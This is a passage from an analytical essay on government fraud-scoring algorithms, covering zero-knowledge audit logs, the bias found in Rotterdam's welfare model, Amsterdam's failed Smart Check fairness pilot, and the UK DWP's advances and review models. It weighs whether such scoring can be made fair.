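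1. Before deciding any case, the agency writes down its exact rule *R*, adds a long random number *k*, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It publishes the code, *c* = *H*(*R*, *k*). Nobody can feasibly recover the rule from the code, and the agency cannot feasibly find a different rule that produces the same code.
2. For each claimant, the agency publishes similar codes for her data *x* and her result *y*.
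3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that *R*(*x*) = *y* without revealing the rule, the data or the result.
4. It gives the claimant her own data and result, with the random numbers used to encode them, so that she can confirm they match the published codes.

The codes and proofs form a log that the public can verify, according to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a description of a talk on the method. If a court later orders the agency to disclose its rule, the judge can check that it is the rule the agency committed to at the start.

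These proofs would expose an agency that made exceptions for favoured people or rewrote its rule after a complaint. The claimant who scored 75 points would know that the agency had used the same formula for her as for everyone else, but not that it gave her 25 points for moving house, or whether it should have. Robodebt could have passed every such check, because it averaged everyone's income in the same way. The proofs also do not cover what an official does after receiving a score, and an error in the data would remain unless the claimant noticed it.

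In principle, an agency could also use this kind of proof to prove facts about the rule itself. DWP could prove to the public that its advances model does not use nationality. At present, the public has to trust a regulator that saw classified material. But other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, and somebody has to test how the model treats different groups to find out whether they do.

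### Rotterdam's auditors and journalists

Two outside groups examined Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. The first, the city's Court of Audit, is a public body that checks the city's spending and how it carries out policy. It warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to discrimination. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city says it paused the model because internal tests had found bias that it could not remove.

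Journalists then spent nearly two years obtaining the model. Lighthouse Reports had approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access. Even Rotterdam refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in the code of a file of charts. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

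To test the model, the journalists changed people's characteristics in the data and compared the scores. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good put 2.2 times as many people above the high-risk threshold. Being a woman instead of a man raised the chance of a flag by a quarter. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as someone with the opposite characteristics. Age was the most important input, and being young raised the score, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The developers had written a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it never used the script.

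The journalists did not have the results of past investigations, so they could not test whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. Auditors with a legal right to the city's files could have tested this. The journalists also had no power over the city, and they published two years after it stopped using the model. Their work is the best public account of how such a system treats people, but it depended on one city's unusual openness and a clerical error.

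Random checks in Rotterdam found some irregularity, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. If the model was 50% more effective, as the city's own evaluation found, roughly 32% of the people it selected would have had an irregularity. In 1,000 investigations a year, the model would have found about 105 more cases than random selection, but the city would still have investigated about 685 people needlessly.

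### How Amsterdam tried to make a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began work on Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

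The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its comments persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could question officials but had no power to stop the pilot, and the city continued with it. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

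To measure bias, the city first had to decide what counted as fair. The original model gave these results, according to Lighthouse Reports:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

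The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on each group. That choice is defensible, since the harm comes from being investigated without cause, but it is political, and elected councillors had no part in it.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, they did the opposite. The reweighting largely closed the gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap on the fourth measure and made the model less fair to parents, a group the city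 had not tested. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, a developer cannot equalise all these measures at once.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It performed no better than caseworkers, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than non-Dutch applicants and men. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, though part of it may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would have been the same size, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one in five such pilots.

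Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another twelve months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

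The model was stopped not by any of the assessments but by a test on real applications, with criteria the city had chosen beforehand, and by a politician who expected to answer for the result. The city also let Lighthouse write its own tests, ran them on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing, and gave Lighthouse the totals. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, although the journalists had to trust the city's figures and the city could not reproduce some of its earlier results.

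### DWP's fairness checks

DWP has told the public much less, and often only under pressure. The Public Law Project obtained an early fairness analysis of the advances model through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP promised to publish such analyses after criticism from the Public Accounts Committee, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

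The assessment that followed in July 2025 compares how often the model refers each group with how often officials then reject the request. DWP considers the model to be working well if a group with more referrals also has a higher rejection rate. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected the same proportion of referred requests from both groups. If the model referred 2% of one group's requests and 1% of the other's, and officials rejected half of those referred from each group, a referral would be equally reliable for both. But people in the first group would be twice as likely to be referred needlessly, which would be unfair by the measure Amsterdam chose.

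DWP calls a difference between groups "notable" only if one group's rate is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the other's. By that standard, the gap between women's and men's rates of wrongful flags in Amsterdam's pilot would not have counted as notable.

DWP tested for only one legally protected characteristic, age. It could not test for race or sex because too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could at least survey a sample of the people it refers.

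A regulator's approval can also rest partly on the agency's own account. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. Besides the classified material, it considered DWP's fairness assessment and register entry, and reports by two other public bodies. It concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. But the fairness assessment shows that the model refers non-UK nationals more often, so the conclusion holds only if this is not true of EU citizens or if a needless referral is not a disadvantage.

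### A new model for reviewing claims

DWP also reviews existing Universal Credit claims to check that they are correct. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose which claims to review, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. In November 2026 DWP told MPs that it had since begun a live test of a model that does this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, but that researchers warn the model could disadvantage some claimants.

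Four weeks before that report, DWP answered an MP who had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the figures differed between protected groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The reply may be literally true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and the advances model refers requests for payment to ordinary officials. But the MP learned nothing about either model from it. A parliamentary question creates a forum, but a minister can satisfy it with a narrow answer unless somebody follows it up, as the Public Accounts Committee did with the advances model.

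Testing a new way to select reviews is reasonable, since the existing one found errors less often than a random sample did. DWP already includes some randomly chosen requests among those the advances model refers, without telling staff which are which. If it does the same with reviews and publishes the results by group, outsiders can judge whether the new model is worth using. DWP should also state in advance what result would make it stop, as Amsterdam in effect did. The fairness assessment of the advances model is no substitute for this test, because it covers a different model and a different decision.

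### Whether to repair fraud scoring or abandon it

Defenders of fraud scoring can point out that after Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias in the caseworker process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, thinks the city avoided the real problem. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials whose bias nobody tried to correct.

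Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who informally advised the city, considered the project a mistake from the start. He argued that correcting for nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for that might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. He also doubts that a government is entitled to judge people's future behaviour from past data. The first objection applies equally to caseworkers, and the second fits Smart Check poorly because the system looked for errors in applications people had already made.

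Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. Amsterdam tried to avoid this problem by having investigators recheck flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. The corrected model did well on those applications but then failed in the pilot, so careful preparation did not remove the need to experiment on people who needed the money.

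Careful design cannot make a fraud score legitimate in advance, though this does not justify abandoning every such score. The model has to do clearly better than both caseworkers and a lottery, by enough to justify what happens to the people it wrongly selects. Rotterdam's model failed that test badly, since it found perhaps 105 more cases a year than a lottery and sent investigators disproportionately into the homes of migrant mothers. The case for DWP's advances model is stronger, because it is about three times as effective as random selection and a mistaken referral typically causes a day's delay. But its savings are small and its effects by race and sex are untested, which weakens the case considerably.

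De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who have not claimed benefits they are entitled to. Such a model would make mistakes too, but the people it wrongly selected would only receive a letter about a benefit they could not get.
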